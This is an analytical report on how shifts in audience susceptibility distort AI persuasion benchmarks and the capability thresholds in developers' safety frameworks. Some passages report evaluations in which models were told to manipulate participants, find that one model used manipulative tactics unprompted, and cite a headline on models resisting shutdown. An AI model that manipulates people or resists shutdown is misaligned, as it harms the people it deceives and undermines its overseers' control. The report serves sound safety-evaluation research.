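Researchers can tell a change in the audience from a change in the model by testing an old model again on new people. No published study seems to have done this to measure audience drift. However, the 2025 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues happened to test four models more than once over about five months, and the models' scores showed no clear trend.

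### Why scores from different years aren't comparable

A new model may score higher than last year's because of better training, a better prompt, an easier topic or a more receptive audience. The 2025 experiments show how much developers' and researchers' choices can matter. Post-training, the later stages of training that shape how a model behaves, raised persuasiveness by as much as 51%. Models prompted to concentrate on facts and evidence moved people by 10.60 points, 27% more than the 8.34 points for models told only to be as persuasive as they could. The most persuasive combinations of model, prompt and training moved people by 15.9 points, 69% more than the average combination.

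Gains of this size could hide a large loss of influence. Suppose a new model would be 51% more persuasive than its predecessor if both were tested on the same audience, but the audience has changed and every message now moves people 34% less. The two changes cancel out (1.51 × 0.66 ≈ 1), so the published score stays the same. A 69% gain would hide a 41% fall.

AI moved people by about 13 points in the 2026 experiments, against an average of 9.4 in 2025, but this doesn't mean the British public became easier to persuade. The 2026 experiments used mostly newer models and gave all of them the fact-based prompt. They also covered only ten proposals, which expert debaters had picked as the ones they expected to argue best.

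The test format matters too. *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026) repeats an earlier warning that two persuasiveness scores aren't comparable if one system interacts with people more than the other.

Pooling the existing studies doesn't solve the problem. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models*, by Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, combines 12 comparisons of AI and human persuaders from seven studies with 17,422 participants. The average difference was 0.02 standard deviations, which chance could explain. The results move from a slight human advantage in 2021 and 2022 towards equality in 2024 and 2025. But people in the early studies saw a single short message from a GPT-3 model, while in most of the later comparisons they had a conversation with GPT-4 or Claude. The outcomes also differed, from support for a policy to answers in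 a quiz, and one study only asked people how effective a message seemed. Hölbling and colleagues suggest the trend may reflect how people deployed the models rather than how the models developed.

Hölbling and colleagues also tried to adjust for the type of model, the format and the subject together. After this adjustment, the GPT-3 models surprisingly looked more persuasive than the GPT-4 models. But the analysis estimated five differences from only 12 results, and they warn that it may have fitted noise.

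Even a much larger collection of such comparisons could miss a general change in the audience. If AI and humans both move people by 8 points one year and 4 points a few years later, the audience's response has halved, but the difference between AI and humans is still zero.

### Four models with repeat scores

Hackenburg and colleagues ran their 2025 experiments in three rounds and used some models in more than one. The table gives each model's persuasive effect in points, with the 95% confidence interval in brackets. The Llama models are from Meta, and the others are from OpenAI.

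| Model | December 2024 to January 2025 | March to April 2025 | April to May 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (August 2024 version) | 8.43 (7.93 to 8.93) | 8.45 (7.20 to 9.69) | 8.62 (7.81 to 9.43) |
| GPT-4.5 | – | 11.42 (10.07 to 12.76) | 10.50 (9.66 to 11.35) |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 8.70 (8.09 to 9.31) | 8.10 (7.48 to 8.71) | – |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5.24 (4.20 to 6.29) | 5.92 (5.06 to 6.78) | – |

Two models went up and two went down, all by less than a point, and chance could explain each change.

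This is the closest thing so far to a direct repetition, but the researchers designed the rounds to compare models and training methods, not audiences. The first-round scores in the table come from conversations about ten political issues, while the later rounds covered nearly 700. The 76,977 participations also came from only 42,357 people, so many took part more than once.

The period was also short, at four months. If the rounds were independent, the change in GPT-4o's score between the first and last would have a 95% confidence interval of roughly −0.8 to +1.1 points, so a fall of more than about 9% is unlikely. But a steady fall of 9% every four months would add up to 25% in a year, which would matter a great deal for a benchmark.

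The same experiments show how easily a researcher could mistake a model update for a change in the audience. OpenAI's March 2025 version of GPT-4o scored 11.80. A researcher who tested "GPT-4o" in December and again in April, without checking the version, could have recorded a 40% rise and concluded that the public had become easier to persuade.

### Correcting a score with an anchor

An anchor is an unchanged model or set of messages that researchers test again in each round to reveal changes in the audience. Here is an invented example:

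| | Year one | Year two |
|---|---|---|
| Old model (the anchor) | 8 points | 6 points |
| New model | – | 9 points |

Someone who compares only the two models' first scores would say that AI persuasion had improved by one point, from 8 to 9. But in year two the new model beat the old one by three points with the same audience. To estimate what the new model would have scored in year one, researchers have to decide how the audience's resistance works. If people now give every message three quarters of its former weight, the drift is proportional. If every model loses the same two points, it is additive:

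$$\text{proportional: } 9 \times \frac{8}{6} = 12 \qquad\qquad \text{additive: } 9 + (8 - 6) = 11$$

The earlier discounting formula predicts proportional drift if people recognise both models' text equally often and discount it equally. Additive drift could happen if everyone had already learned from the news a few striking facts that all models used to rely on. Every model would then lose roughly what those facts had contributed.

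A second anchor would help show whether the drift is proportional or additive. If a stronger old model scored 12 points in year one, it should now score 9 under proportional drift and 10 under additive drift. But telling 9 from 10 takes a very large experiment. In the last round of the 2025 experiments, GPT-4o's score had a standard error of about 0.4 points. If all the scores in the example were that uncertain and their errors were independent, the 95% confidence interval would be about 9.8 to 14.2 for the proportional estimate of 12, and about 9.6 to 12.4 for the additive estimate of 11.

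Researchers need only the year-two results to conclude that the new model is more persuasive than the old one. They can therefore be more confident in that ranking than in their estimate of what the new model would have scored in year one.

### When an anchor misleads

People may have learned to resist the old model's style without becoming more resistant to AI in general. Readers who have seen thousands of messages in GPT-4o's style might ignore another one but respond normally to a new model that writes differently. In the example, the new model's score of 9 points would then need no correction, and adjusting it by the anchor would inflate it to 11 or 12.

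To check whether the old model's style caused the drop, researchers could have a new model rewrite the old messages in the new model's style while keeping the same arguments. If the rewritten messages brought the effect back from 6 points to 8, the old style was the cause. If they also scored 6, people would be resisting something else, such as the arguments or AI-written text in general. Using several anchors with different styles would also make the result depend less on any one model's habits.

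An anchor's facts can go out of date as well. An argument about rail fares that cites 2025 prices will sound odd in 2029, and a government may have adopted the policy by then. Researchers could include some issues that have hardly changed, and compare people who start with the same opinion, so that they don't mistake a general shift in opinion for resistance.

Companies can also withdraw an anchor. Most leading models run on the developer's computers, and outsiders can't test them once the developer switches them off. Social scientists already have this problem with social media. Munger's *Is The Best Social Science Good Enough?* discusses experiments that researchers ran on Facebook and Instagram in 2020 and published in 2023. In one, some users saw posts in chronological order instead of the order chosen by an algorithm. Instagram made its feed much more algorithmic in 2021, so nobody can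 repeat the experiment on the platform as it was.

If researchers know early enough that the old anchor will be withdrawn, they can link it to a new one by testing both in the same round. In the example, the old model scored 6 and the new one 9 in year two. Suppose the old model is unavailable in year three and the new one scores 7.5. The audience's response has fallen by another sixth, so the old model would probably have scored 5. But each link adds sampling error, and people may learn the new anchor's style too.

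Models that anyone can download avoid this problem, because researchers can keep a copy. Llama 3.1 405B would be a good candidate, since it was about as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. Fixed messages are even easier to keep. The 200-word messages that GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 wrote for the 2025 experiments moved people by 6.1 and 6.9 points, and researchers could show them unchanged to new people in 2030. But a fixed message can't answer objections, so researchers couldn't use it to test whether people had become better at arguing with a chatbot.

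### Testing human persuaders in the same round

An anchor's score alone can't show whether people have become more resistant to AI or to persuasion in general. Human persuaders can help distinguish the two if they attempt the same task in each round and participants are randomly assigned to a human or the AI.

| Old model's score | Human persuaders' score | Likely explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Falls | Falls by a similar share | People are harder to persuade in general, the topics have become familiar, or the sample has changed |
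| Falls | Stays the same | People discount AI-written text, or only this model's style |
| Rises | Stays the same | People trust AI more |
| Stays the same | Falls | The new human persuaders are less skilled |

The second row is the clearest sign of resistance to AI. The first row is ambiguous because readers who can't tell AI text from human text may become suspicious of both.

Human persuaders are a less stable comparison than a stored model. Each round needs new recruits or people who have had more practice, and either group may have learned from AI. The debaters in the 2026 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues made 54% more factual claims per conversation after coaching with an AI tool. Some persuaders might also ask a chatbot what to write, which is partly why the researchers blocked copying and pasting. An archive of old human-written messages would avoid these changes, but the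 messages couldn't respond to the reader.

### Does experience with AI cause the change?

If scores fall, researchers could start to check whether contact with AI is responsible by recording how much each participant uses chatbots and reporting results separately for light and heavy users. Suppose that light users move by 10 points and heavy users by 6. If the share of heavy users grows from 20% to 60%, the average falls from 9.2 to 7.6, although neither group's response has changed.

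This would suggest that the average will level off at around 6 once almost everyone is a heavy user. But the early heavy users may have been sceptical from the start, in which case people who take up chatbots later might still move by 10. The same objection applies to evidence that experience makes no difference. In *Train Yourself as an LLM*, each additional step on the scale of AI experience was associated with only 2% lower odds of a successful persuasion attempt. The confidence interval ran from 23% lower to 25% higher, so the trial could have missed a moderate effect in either direction.

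Following the same people over several years would show whether their responses change as they use AI more. Talk2AI, the Italian project by Carrillo and colleagues, randomly assigned each person to one of four named models and recorded every conversation, both of which would be useful in such a study. Measuring a change in the audience would also need a control group, a fixed position for the AI to argue, and years of follow-up instead of weeks.

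The strongest evidence about cause would come from randomly assigning people's experience with AI persuasion. Researchers could randomly assign half the participants to spend a month with a chatbot that argues for various positions, and the other half to use one that only answers questions. Both groups would then talk to the same new persuader about the same topic. Any difference beyond chance in how much the groups were persuaded would come from that month. Google used random assignment to measure what people had learned from its advertisements, and the LLMimic trial used it to test a lesson about AI.

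A month in an experiment is still very different from years of public experience. *Gnostic notes on temporal validity* (Jang, Offer-Westort and colleagues, 2024) points out that experiments usually assume one person's treatment doesn't affect another person's response. Public learning breaks this assumption. If a friend tells you how a chatbot misled her, you may become more careful without having used it. People in both groups would have friends like that and read the same news, so comparing the groups would miss whatever the whole public had learned.

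### Who is taking the test?

Paid research participants may change faster than everyone else. Chandler, Paolacci and colleagues (2015), in *Using Nonnaive Participants Can Reduce Effect Sizes*, had people complete the same 12 experimental tasks twice, between a few days and a month apart. The effects were markedly smaller the second time, especially for people given a different version of the task than before. Someone who has seen both versions may find it easier to guess what the researchers are comparing.

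This could be a serious problem for persuasion benchmarks because so many recruit participants from the same source. Hackenburg and colleagues recruited in both 2025 and 2026 through Prolific, a website where people are paid to take part in studies. Prolific also supplied participants for five of the seven studies in the meta-analysis. If its regular participants tire of arguing with chatbots about government policy, an anchor's score will fall even if the rest of the public is as easy to persuade as before.

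It isn't clear how large this effect would be. *Tapped out or barely tapped?*, a paper on Amazon's Mechanical Turk participant pool, notes that few studies have shown that previous exposure changes people's behaviour there. Experienced workers do score higher on some well-known reasoning puzzles. Persuasion experiments may be more vulnerable than most because their purpose is obvious, but the steady scores in 2025 suggest that repeat participation did not distort results much over a few months.

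The Association for Psychological Science's article on experienced participants reports the researchers' advice to track people's participation history, recruit larger samples, and use new procedures and materials. But an anchor has to stay the same, so for measuring drift it makes more sense to keep the materials and change the participants.

Each round could include both regulars and people who have never taken part in an AI persuasion study. If the anchor falls from 8 points to 6 among regulars but stays at 8 among newcomers, the panel has changed but the public probably hasn't. *Does Intuition Cause Cooperation?* applied similar reasoning to a known result that several attempts had failed to reproduce. It repeated the experiment with newcomers only, because the effect should have returned if participants' experience had been hiding it.

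Some participants may be AI agents. Sean Westwood showed in 2025 that an AI agent could fill in online surveys and pass nearly all the standard checks for careless or automated answers. Raters suspected AI use in almost a fifth of the paid survey answers in the study described earlier.

Automated answers could be mistaken for a change in the audience, in either direction. If people move by 10 points but 20% of the participants are AI agents whose answers don't move, the measured effect is 8 points. If the agents are very agreeable and move by 20 points, it is 12. Human persuaders tested in the same round wouldn't necessarily reveal the problem, because the agents could distort their scores in the same way. Researchers could check by repeating a small part of the test in person, or with people whose identity they have confirmed.

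### Can simulated audiences measure drift?

If the same language models play the participants every year, they will respond to the same messages in much the same way. A simulated audience is therefore useful for comparing persuaders, but it can't show that real people have changed.

Replacing the simulator with the latest model doesn't fix this. The new model may have been trained on more recent complaints about chatbots and so imitate a more suspicious public, but it will also differ from the old one in many unrelated ways. In an earlier comparison of three simulated audiences, the choice of simulator changed which persuader appeared strongest. A persuader might score lower with a new simulator only because the developer trained that simulator to be less agreeable.

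In 2025, Hackenburg and colleagues built something close to a simulated audience by training a version of GPT-4o on 56,283 conversations to predict how far a person's opinion would move. At each turn of a new conversation, this model chose from at least 12 possible replies the one it predicted would be most persuasive. This raised the persuasive effect of two Llama models by 2.32 points, from 7.3. For OpenAI's and xAI's models, the average gain was only 0.63 points, from 9.8. The predictions evidently matched real people well enough to help the weaker persuaders. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that the stronger models' possible replies may have been too similar for the choice to matter much.

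Picking the better of several replies is easier than predicting the size of an effect. Still, a predictor of this kind could help measure drift if researchers never retrained it. It was trained on people's reactions from December 2024 and January 2025, so it could estimate how that audience would have responded to a conversation held in 2028. If real people consistently changed their minds less than it predicted, they might have become more resistant. But the prediction might also be wrong because the 2028 model argued in ways that were absent from the training data. Researchers could test for that by including some conversations with an old model.

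### How long does a result stay valid?

In *Temporal Validity*, the political scientist Munger defines temporal validity as a kind of external validity (how well a finding applies outside the original study) in which the target setting is in the future. He adds that the target setting is always in the future, because by the time anyone uses a result, the world in which researchers obtained it no longer exists. A persuasion score from 2026 has temporal validity in 2029 to the extent that it describes how the model would affect people then.

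According to Jang and colleagues, Munger argues that applying a finding to a new setting requires knowledge of that setting, and nobody knows the future. They think he is too pessimistic. Some changes, such as the COVID-19 pandemic, are unforeseeable, but others happen because people learn and adapt, which researchers can study. They draw on the economist Robert Lucas, who argued in 1976 that economic models that work in the short run can fail later because people change their behaviour.

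The reason AI persuasion scores fall helps to predict what will happen next. As in advertising, a new style can overcome people's boredom with the old one, but it can't overcome a general distrust of chatbots.

Jang and colleagues note that AI companies have a strong incentive to tune their models to well-known benchmarks, which can change what a high score means even if the audience stays the same. An anchor model avoids this problem because nobody retrains it.

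Statistical methods can also show how quickly a result becomes unreliable. *Bounding Knowledge Decay From Agnostic Temporal Generalization* derives limits on how uncertain an estimate becomes over time, under stricter or looser assumptions. A developer could use these limits to widen the margin of error on a persuasion score each year until someone repeats the test.

Researchers can notice that the audience may be changing without running a full repeat, which is expensive. *Knowledge Decays* argues that simple descriptions of the world cost much less to keep up to date than experiments on cause and effect. Researchers could run a short survey every few months, asking people whether they trust chatbots, how often they use them, and who they think wrote an unlabelled message. A sudden change in the answers would be a good reason to run the next anchor test early, but it wouldn't show that persuasion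 had weakened, since ratings and persuasion often diverge.

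## What would audience drift do to capability thresholds in safety frameworks?

AI developers use capability thresholds to decide when a model needs further assessment or stronger safeguards. If people become harder to persuade, a new model could stay below a persuasion threshold that it would have crossed with an earlier audience. This result would be reasonable if the public had become safer, but a mistake if only the test participants had grown wary or if persuaders could easily get around the wariness.

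### OpenAI's persuasion levels

In December 2023 OpenAI published a beta version of its *Preparedness Framework*, which tracked persuasion alongside cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and model autonomy. A model rated low was about as persuasive as a very poor piece of human writing. A model rated medium matched typical human writing, such as an average news article, and one rated high matched an exceptional politician who can change a whole country. A model rated critical could persuade almost anyone to act against their own interests. OpenAI would release a model only if it scored medium or lower with safeguards in place.

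All the levels below critical compare the model with human writers or speakers, so they depend on how people respond to both. In August 2024 OpenAI rated GPT-4o as just inside the medium level, because its articles were more persuasive than those of professional writers in 3 of 12 comparisons, though not overall. The critical level has no human comparison, so it would be harder to reach if people became more resistant to persuasion.

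OpenAI removed persuasion from the framework in April 2025. The new version tracks a risk only if it could plausibly cause severe harm, meaning thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The risk must also be measurable and new, and the harm must be immediate or irreparable. OpenAI said it would handle persuasion through its rules for model behavior, its restrictions on political campaigning and lobbying, and its investigations of misuse.

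Oren Etzioni, a former head of the Allen Institute for AI, told *Fortune* that the decision was a mistake because language models were becoming more persuasive. The last condition is also questionable, because influence on public opinion would probably build up slowly. Leaving out slow harms relies on people noticing and correcting them in time. Growing public resistance would make that more likely and growing trust in chatbots would make it less likely, but a company without a persuasion threshold has less reason to find out which is happening.

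Persuasion scores from different years are hard to compare, which makes OpenAI's requirement that a risk be measurable easier to defend. Anthropic had made a similar point in its Responsible Scaling Policy of October 2024, where it recognised highly persuasive models as a potential risk but did not think anyone understood the capability well enough to make a commitment about it.

### DeepMind's harmful manipulation level

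Google DeepMind (2025), by contrast, announced a "critical capability level" for harmful manipulation in September 2025, a threshold at which a model could pose a heightened risk of severe harm without extra safeguards. A company representative quoted in Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025) said the company had developed new tests for this, some with human participants.

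Version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), published in April, contains the current wording. A model reaches the level if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in certain high-stakes contexts over the course of its conversations, and if this is reasonably likely to cause "additional expected harm at severe scale". DeepMind warns that the level is exploratory and may change substantially.

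A footnote defines "additional" as compared with a world without generative AI. That baseline becomes harder to observe every year. DeepMind can ask a control group to read information cards instead of using a chatbot, but the people in that group have still lived with AI-written text for years. If that exposure has made them suspicious of one-sided arguments in general, the cards will persuade them less than they would have in a world without generative AI, and comparing the chatbot with the cards would not reveal the difference.

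DeepMind also sets alert thresholds slightly below each critical level, because a model might reach that level before the next full assessment. It can test more often or adjust these thresholds if AI is improving too fast for the safety buffer. If a model reaches an alert threshold but its risks seem acceptable and its abilities are still far from the critical level, DeepMind can update the threshold.

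These rules tie new assessments to changes in the model. DeepMind fully assesses a new frontier model before first releasing it, and repeats the assessment for a later version if the model has gained important new abilities. If the public became more trusting of chatbots, an unchanged model could become more dangerous without triggering a new assessment. DeepMind could still notice the danger, because it monitors models after release and reviews the framework at least once a year.

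DeepMind already counts on the public's ability to adapt when it decides how well to protect a model from theft. For a model that reaches the manipulation level, it recommends "security level 2+", which includes measures against insiders and well-resourced criminal groups. It argues against stronger protection because the harm would develop relatively slowly and because of the "viability of social defenses against large-scale misuse". The recommendation is still stricter than in version 3.0, and it matches the one for models that could help with weapons or cyberattacks.

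### How DeepMind tests for manipulation

The main evidence behind DeepMind's approach comes from nine experimental studies that Akbulut and colleagues ran across three countries. The researchers define manipulation as persuasion that gets around a person's ability to reason, for example by exploiting a bias or misrepresenting the facts. Rational persuasion relies on evidence the person is free to examine and reject.

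Participants talked with the model for at least five turns and then had chances to act on their view, including one that involved money. In one version, the researchers gave the model a hidden goal and told it to use particular manipulative tactics. In another, they gave it the goal but told it not to deceive anyone or invent facts.

Akbulut and colleagues measured how often the model used manipulative tactics and how often people changed their beliefs or behaviour. The second measure includes changes brought about by good evidence. As audiences drift, people might learn to resist threats and flattery but respond to facts as before. The second measure could then stay nearly the same even though the model had lost much of its power to manipulate.

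The studies could not test severe harm directly because inflicting it on participants would be unethical, so the researchers used smaller harms as an indicator. *Protecting people from harmful manipulation* (King, 2026), DeepMind's summary of the work, cautions that behaviour in such a controlled setting does not necessarily predict behaviour in the real world. It also reports that the AI was least effective on health, and that success in one subject did not predict success in another. Drift might also differ between subjects, and people who have learned to distrust a chatbot's investment tips may still believe what it tells them about vitamins.

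Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) describes a smaller version of the test, with 610 people in Britain. Of these, 421 talked to a chatbot that had instructions to persuade them and a list of manipulative tactics it could use. The other 189 read cards. Gemini 3 Pro influenced people more than the cards did on most measures, but not significantly more than the older Gemini 2.5 Pro. DeepMind concluded that the new model had not reached the critical level and was not close to the alert threshold.

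A study of this size could miss a fairly large improvement. If each model talked to about 210 people and half of them changed their minds, the margin of error on the difference between the two models would be about 10 percentage points. Including the older model was still a good decision because it provides a rough reference point.

Gemini 3 Pro used manipulative tactics more often than Gemini 2.5 Pro, even when nobody asked it to persuade. DeepMind saw no evidence that this made it more effective. Outside testers sent it about 75,000 prompts on subjects such as extremism and threats to democracy and found few openly harmful answers.

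Google DeepMind has since expanded the coverage of harmful manipulation in its safety reports, from about three pages for Gemini 3 Pro to about 15 in the *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026).

### The EU code and other developers

The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, requires signatories that develop the most advanced models to assess four risks, including harmful manipulation. This risk covers strategically distorting the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or important decision-makers, especially through long conversations and where people cannot reasonably detect the influence.

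The public's ability to recognise AI persuasion therefore affects whether a case fits the code's description. A model fits less well if people learn to notice the tactic it relies on, and more closely if its purpose becomes harder to detect, even when its persuasion score stays the same.

The code sets no numerical threshold, but it requires developers to define their own measurable risk tiers, including at least one the model has not reached, and to explain why they consider the remaining risk acceptable. Two developers could use different audiences and both report that their models are below the relevant tier. Akbulut and colleagues note that the EU's AI Act and the code define manipulation mainly by its harmful outcomes. The Act bans subliminal techniques, for instance, only if they cause or are likely to cause significant harm. By that standard, public resistance to a tactic does reduce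 the risk.

Other developers have adopted the same category. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) assesses harmful manipulation as a dual-use capability, alongside cyberattacks and weapons. METR (2025), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has put online a version of a developer's framework from November 2025. It lists manipulation, cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control as the four primary risks, the same four as in the EU code.

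### Fixed scores, human comparisons and expected harm

Suppose a developer had to choose a threshold after the 2026 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, in which AI moved people by 12.9 points and elite debaters moved them by 8.3. The threshold could be moving people by more than 12 points, or being at least 1.5 times as persuasive as the debaters. The AI in those experiments would cross both. The table shows what would happen if people later gave messages only three quarters of their former weight.

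| | AI's effect (points) | Debaters' effect (points) | AI's effect divided by the debaters' | 12-point alarm | 1.5-times alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 result | 12.9 | 8.3 | 1.55 | On | On |
| People discount all text | 9.7 | 6.2 | 1.55 | Off | On |
| People discount only AI text | 9.7 | 8.3 | 1.17 | Off | Off |

The reason is easy to see in symbols. Let $s$ be the share of its former weight that people give to any message, and $a$ the further share that they give to AI messages. Then

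$$\frac{\text{new AI effect}}{\text{new human effect}} = \frac{s \times a \times \text{old AI effect}}{s \times \text{old human effect}} = a \times \frac{\text{old AI effect}}{\text{old human effect}}$$

General suspicion, $s$, cancels out, so the ratio falls only if people discount AI in particular.

Whether a threshold should use a fixed score or the ratio of AI to human persuasion depends on the danger. The ratio suits elections, because a party that uses AI has an advantage over one that relies on people, and keeps it even if voters become more suspicious of all persuasion. For fraud, the number of victims matters more than whether a human fraudster would have done worse. If everyone becomes harder to cheat, the fixed score correctly shows an improvement and the ratio does not.

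A ratio also becomes unreliable when both effects are small. Suppose the AI moves people by 2 points and humans move them by 1, each with a margin of error of 0.8. At the extremes, the true ratio could be below 1 or above 10. A developer might set off an alarm by chance.

DeepMind reports odds ratios against information cards, and these behave much like a ratio to human persuaders. Imagine that 20% of people change their minds after reading the cards and 36% do after talking to the chatbot. The odds ratio is 2.25. If general suspicion cuts both figures in half, it falls only slightly, to 1.98. If people discount only the chatbot, so that it adds 8 percentage points to the cards' 20% instead of 16, the odds ratio falls to 1.56. (These percentages are invented.)

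A threshold based on expected harm has to take account of much more than the test score. For a single campaign, a rough version is

$$H = N \times c \times p \times h$$

where $N$ is the number of people the campaign can reach, $c$ is the share who have a conversation with its chatbot, $p$ is the extra share of those who act on what it tells them, and $h$ is the average harm from each such action. To get the expected harm, the developer would also multiply by the probability that someone runs the campaign.

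A laboratory test mainly provides evidence about $p$. Suppose a campaign can reach 20 million people, 2% of them have the conversation, and 10% of those act on it. That makes 40,000 people. A few years later, people have become warier and only 5% act, but talking to chatbots has become so normal that 5% of the 20 million have the conversation. Now 50,000 people act on its advice. The test score has halved and the harm has grown by a quarter. (These numbers are invented too.)

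A threshold based on what a model attempts would avoid audience drift completely, because attempts don't depend on how wary the public is. *APE*, a test described in *Revisiting Frontier LLMs’ Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics*, measures how often models try to persuade people of controversial, conspiratorial or harmful positions. In August 2025 several leading models tried almost every time on controversial and conspiratorial topics, and less often on clearly harmful ones. But the test doesn't measure whether anyone would have been persuaded, and the Gemini 3 Pro results show that a model can use more manipulative tactics without having more influence.

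### How drift could mislead a developer

The most dangerous mistake would be to release a stronger model without extra safeguards because the test participants had become wary of AI text. Suppose a developer decides in 2026 that a model needs extra safeguards if it moves people by 15 points. By 2028 it has a model that would have moved the 2026 participants by 17 points, but AI text moves the new participants only three quarters as much, so the model scores 12.75 and falls below the threshold.

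The result might be acceptable if the whole public had changed in the same way. But DeepMind also recruits through Prolific, whose regular participants may have grown warier than everyone else. In that case, the developer would have measured the wariness of an unusually experienced group and released a model that could still move the public by 17 points.

The average persuasive effect can also fall while the people at greatest risk stay just as easy to persuade. This matters for harms like scams, where a few victims can provide most of the profit. Researchers would hardly notice these people in a small test. If 2% of the public were extremely susceptible, a random sample of 421 people would include about eight of them. Some of the most vulnerable people, such as those in a mental health crisis, are also unlikely to take part in an online study.

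Drift could also cause false alarms. In daily life, people may learn to ask a second chatbot, check with a friend, or use software that flags one-sided advice. A test usually removes these defences, because participants have to talk to one model and then answer straight away. In 2029, models might still cross a threshold set in 2026 even though they do little harm outside the test.

A false alarm might lead a developer to train a model to avoid arguing with users, which would also make it worse at talking people out of conspiracy theories or dangerous health beliefs. Staff might also stop taking the alarm seriously. After several false alarms they would be tempted to raise the threshold, and they could easily raise it too far if nobody had worked out whether the audience or the defences around it had changed.

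If people become more trusting, a model's persuasion score rises even though the model hasn't improved. For a threshold meant to prevent harm, the alarm would still be correct. The greater risk is that nobody runs the test, since developers mostly test new models and the change would affect old ones too.

### Should a developer count on public resistance?

Some would argue that audience drift is not a problem, because safety thresholds exist to prevent harm and a model that people have learned to resist is less harmful. Banks, similarly, aren't expected to protect customers against a trick that no longer works on anyone. On this view, keeping a model behind safeguards because it could have fooled the public of 2026 would deprive people of a useful product for no benefit.

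DeepMind's definition fits this view because it refers to expected harm, not to a score. The view also gives companies a sensible incentive, since they would get credit if they made people safer through better education or clear warnings.

But public resistance is less dependable than it looks in a test. In the experiment where participants learned that a chatbot was meant to persuade them, their attitudes changed about half as much. A campaign can avoid that resistance by not revealing its purpose. If people learn to distrust a certain style, a persuader can ask the model for another. In the label experiments, knowing that AI wrote a message often made little difference to how much it persuaded people.

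Resistance can also lapse. People may be alert after a scandal and forget about it a year later, and teenagers who start using chatbots in 2029 won't remember the scandals of 2026. A safeguard inside a model applies to every user from the first day, without each of them having to learn to be careful.

It matters whether a developer can undo its decision. If a company relaxes the safeguards on a model that runs on its own computers, it can tighten them again when people become less careful. It can't take back a model that someone has stolen or that it has released for public download. DeepMind points out that people who obtain a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it works, may be able to remove its safeguards. They could also train the model further to overcome any resistance the public had learned.

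Public resistance is therefore a better reason to relax safeguards on a hosted model than to weaken protection against theft. DeepMind, however, uses social defences to argue against more expensive security. Its argument that manipulation causes harm slowly is stronger, because society would have some time to respond after a theft. But that response would have to work against a model that its new owners could keep improving.

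General suspicion also makes people ignore good advice and honest journalism. This is an additional harm compared with a world without generative AI, but a persuasion test would record it as an improvement.

### Why haven't laboratory effects shown up as mass influence?

Chatbots have strong effects in experiments, but nobody has found clear evidence of AI changing the opinions of a whole country. This gap, which Tadepalli and Kalla described, is one of the main puzzles of 2026. If the public were already resisting AI persuasion, that could explain it.

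The best evidence on its cause is Kalla's eight-week experiment, in which argument meant to go unnoticed had about a tenth of the effect of one open conversation. Kalla assigned people to these groups at random, so the group that barely changed its views was no more resistant by nature than the group that changed a lot. The groups differed in how they encountered the argument. Most people seldom discuss economic policy with a chatbot, and an argument that has to go unnoticed may also be weaker.

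Laboratory results don't suggest widespread resistance either. The 2026 participants moved by almost 13 points, an effect that should have been small if the public had learned to ignore AI persuasion. Outside a paid study, people can close the window, but that takes much less skill than seeing through an argument.

Human persuasion faces the same obstacles. In 2018 Kalla and David Broockman combined 49 field experiments on American election campaigns. Their best estimate of the effect of campaign contact and advertising on people's choice of candidate in general elections was zero. Human persuaders do change opinions in laboratory experiments, so a gap between laboratory and real-life results doesn't show that people have learned to resist AI in particular.

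Some influence may also have gone unnoticed. An opinion poll of 1,000 people has a margin of error of about 3 points, so it would miss a campaign that shifted national opinion by 1 point. Even a clear shift would be hard to attribute to chatbots, since everyone is exposed to them and to the news at the same time. Most of the effect also fades within months, so a campaign that persuaded many people in spring might have little effect on an autumn election.

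The evidence points to limited reach and attention more than to learned resistance. That should worry anyone who sets a threshold, because $c$ in the formula for expected harm can rise much faster than people are likely to learn to resist. A company whose assistant has hundreds of millions of users could extend the reach of AI persuasion in a single software update, for example by having the assistant raise political subjects on its own. A campaign could do something similar by making a chatbot companion that people enjoy talking to.

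The gap between the laboratory and real life still justifies some scepticism about fixed scores. A 15-point effect on study participants who agreed to a conversation may cause no severe harm if hardly anyone would choose to have that conversation outside the study. A developer that uses this argument should say how many people it expects to have such conversations and regularly check that figure against its usage data.

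### What would keep a threshold meaningful?

Developers could test on a schedule as well as when a model changes, and include an anchor every year. Comparing two rounds, each as precise as the last one in the 2025 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, would detect a 1.6-point change in the anchor's score about 80% of the time. Detecting a change half that size would require four times as many participants in each round.

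For a company that trains frontier models, paying for repeated manipulation tests is probably a smaller problem than deliberately trying to mislead hundreds of people in each round. Akbulut and colleagues corrected this afterwards with a video, a written explanation and a compulsory quiz, and had an ethics committee supervise the work. An annual test would need the same care each time. Because the explanations would teach participants about manipulation, the developer would have to recruit different people the next year.

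To protect the most susceptible people, a developer could report how far a model shifts opinions in different groups, as well as on average. This requires a larger study. If 1,000 participants fall into five equal groups, the margin of error for each group is more than twice as wide as for the full sample.

To identify susceptible people, researchers would do better to sort participants by something measured beforehand, such as trust in chatbots, and compare each group with its own control group. Labeling the people who changed their minds most as susceptible would be misleading, because some people's ratings change a lot even without persuasion. A detailed public report could help fraudsters choose their victims, so a developer might publish only the size of the largest effect and give the rest to regulators.

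A safety margin would cover changes between tests. Suppose severe harm becomes likely when a model can move the 2026 audience by 15 points. If models might become 20% more persuasive before the next assessment, the alert threshold should be 12.5 points (15 divided by 1.2). DeepMind's alert thresholds are meant to allow for this kind of progress. If the test audience might also become 25% harder to persuade without anyone noticing, the threshold should be about 9.4 points.

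The AI in the 2026 experiments would already be well above that level. A threshold with a wide margin can flag nearly every capable model, which makes it useless for telling them apart. Testing more often allows a narrower margin, so developers can choose between paying for more tests and accepting more false alarms.

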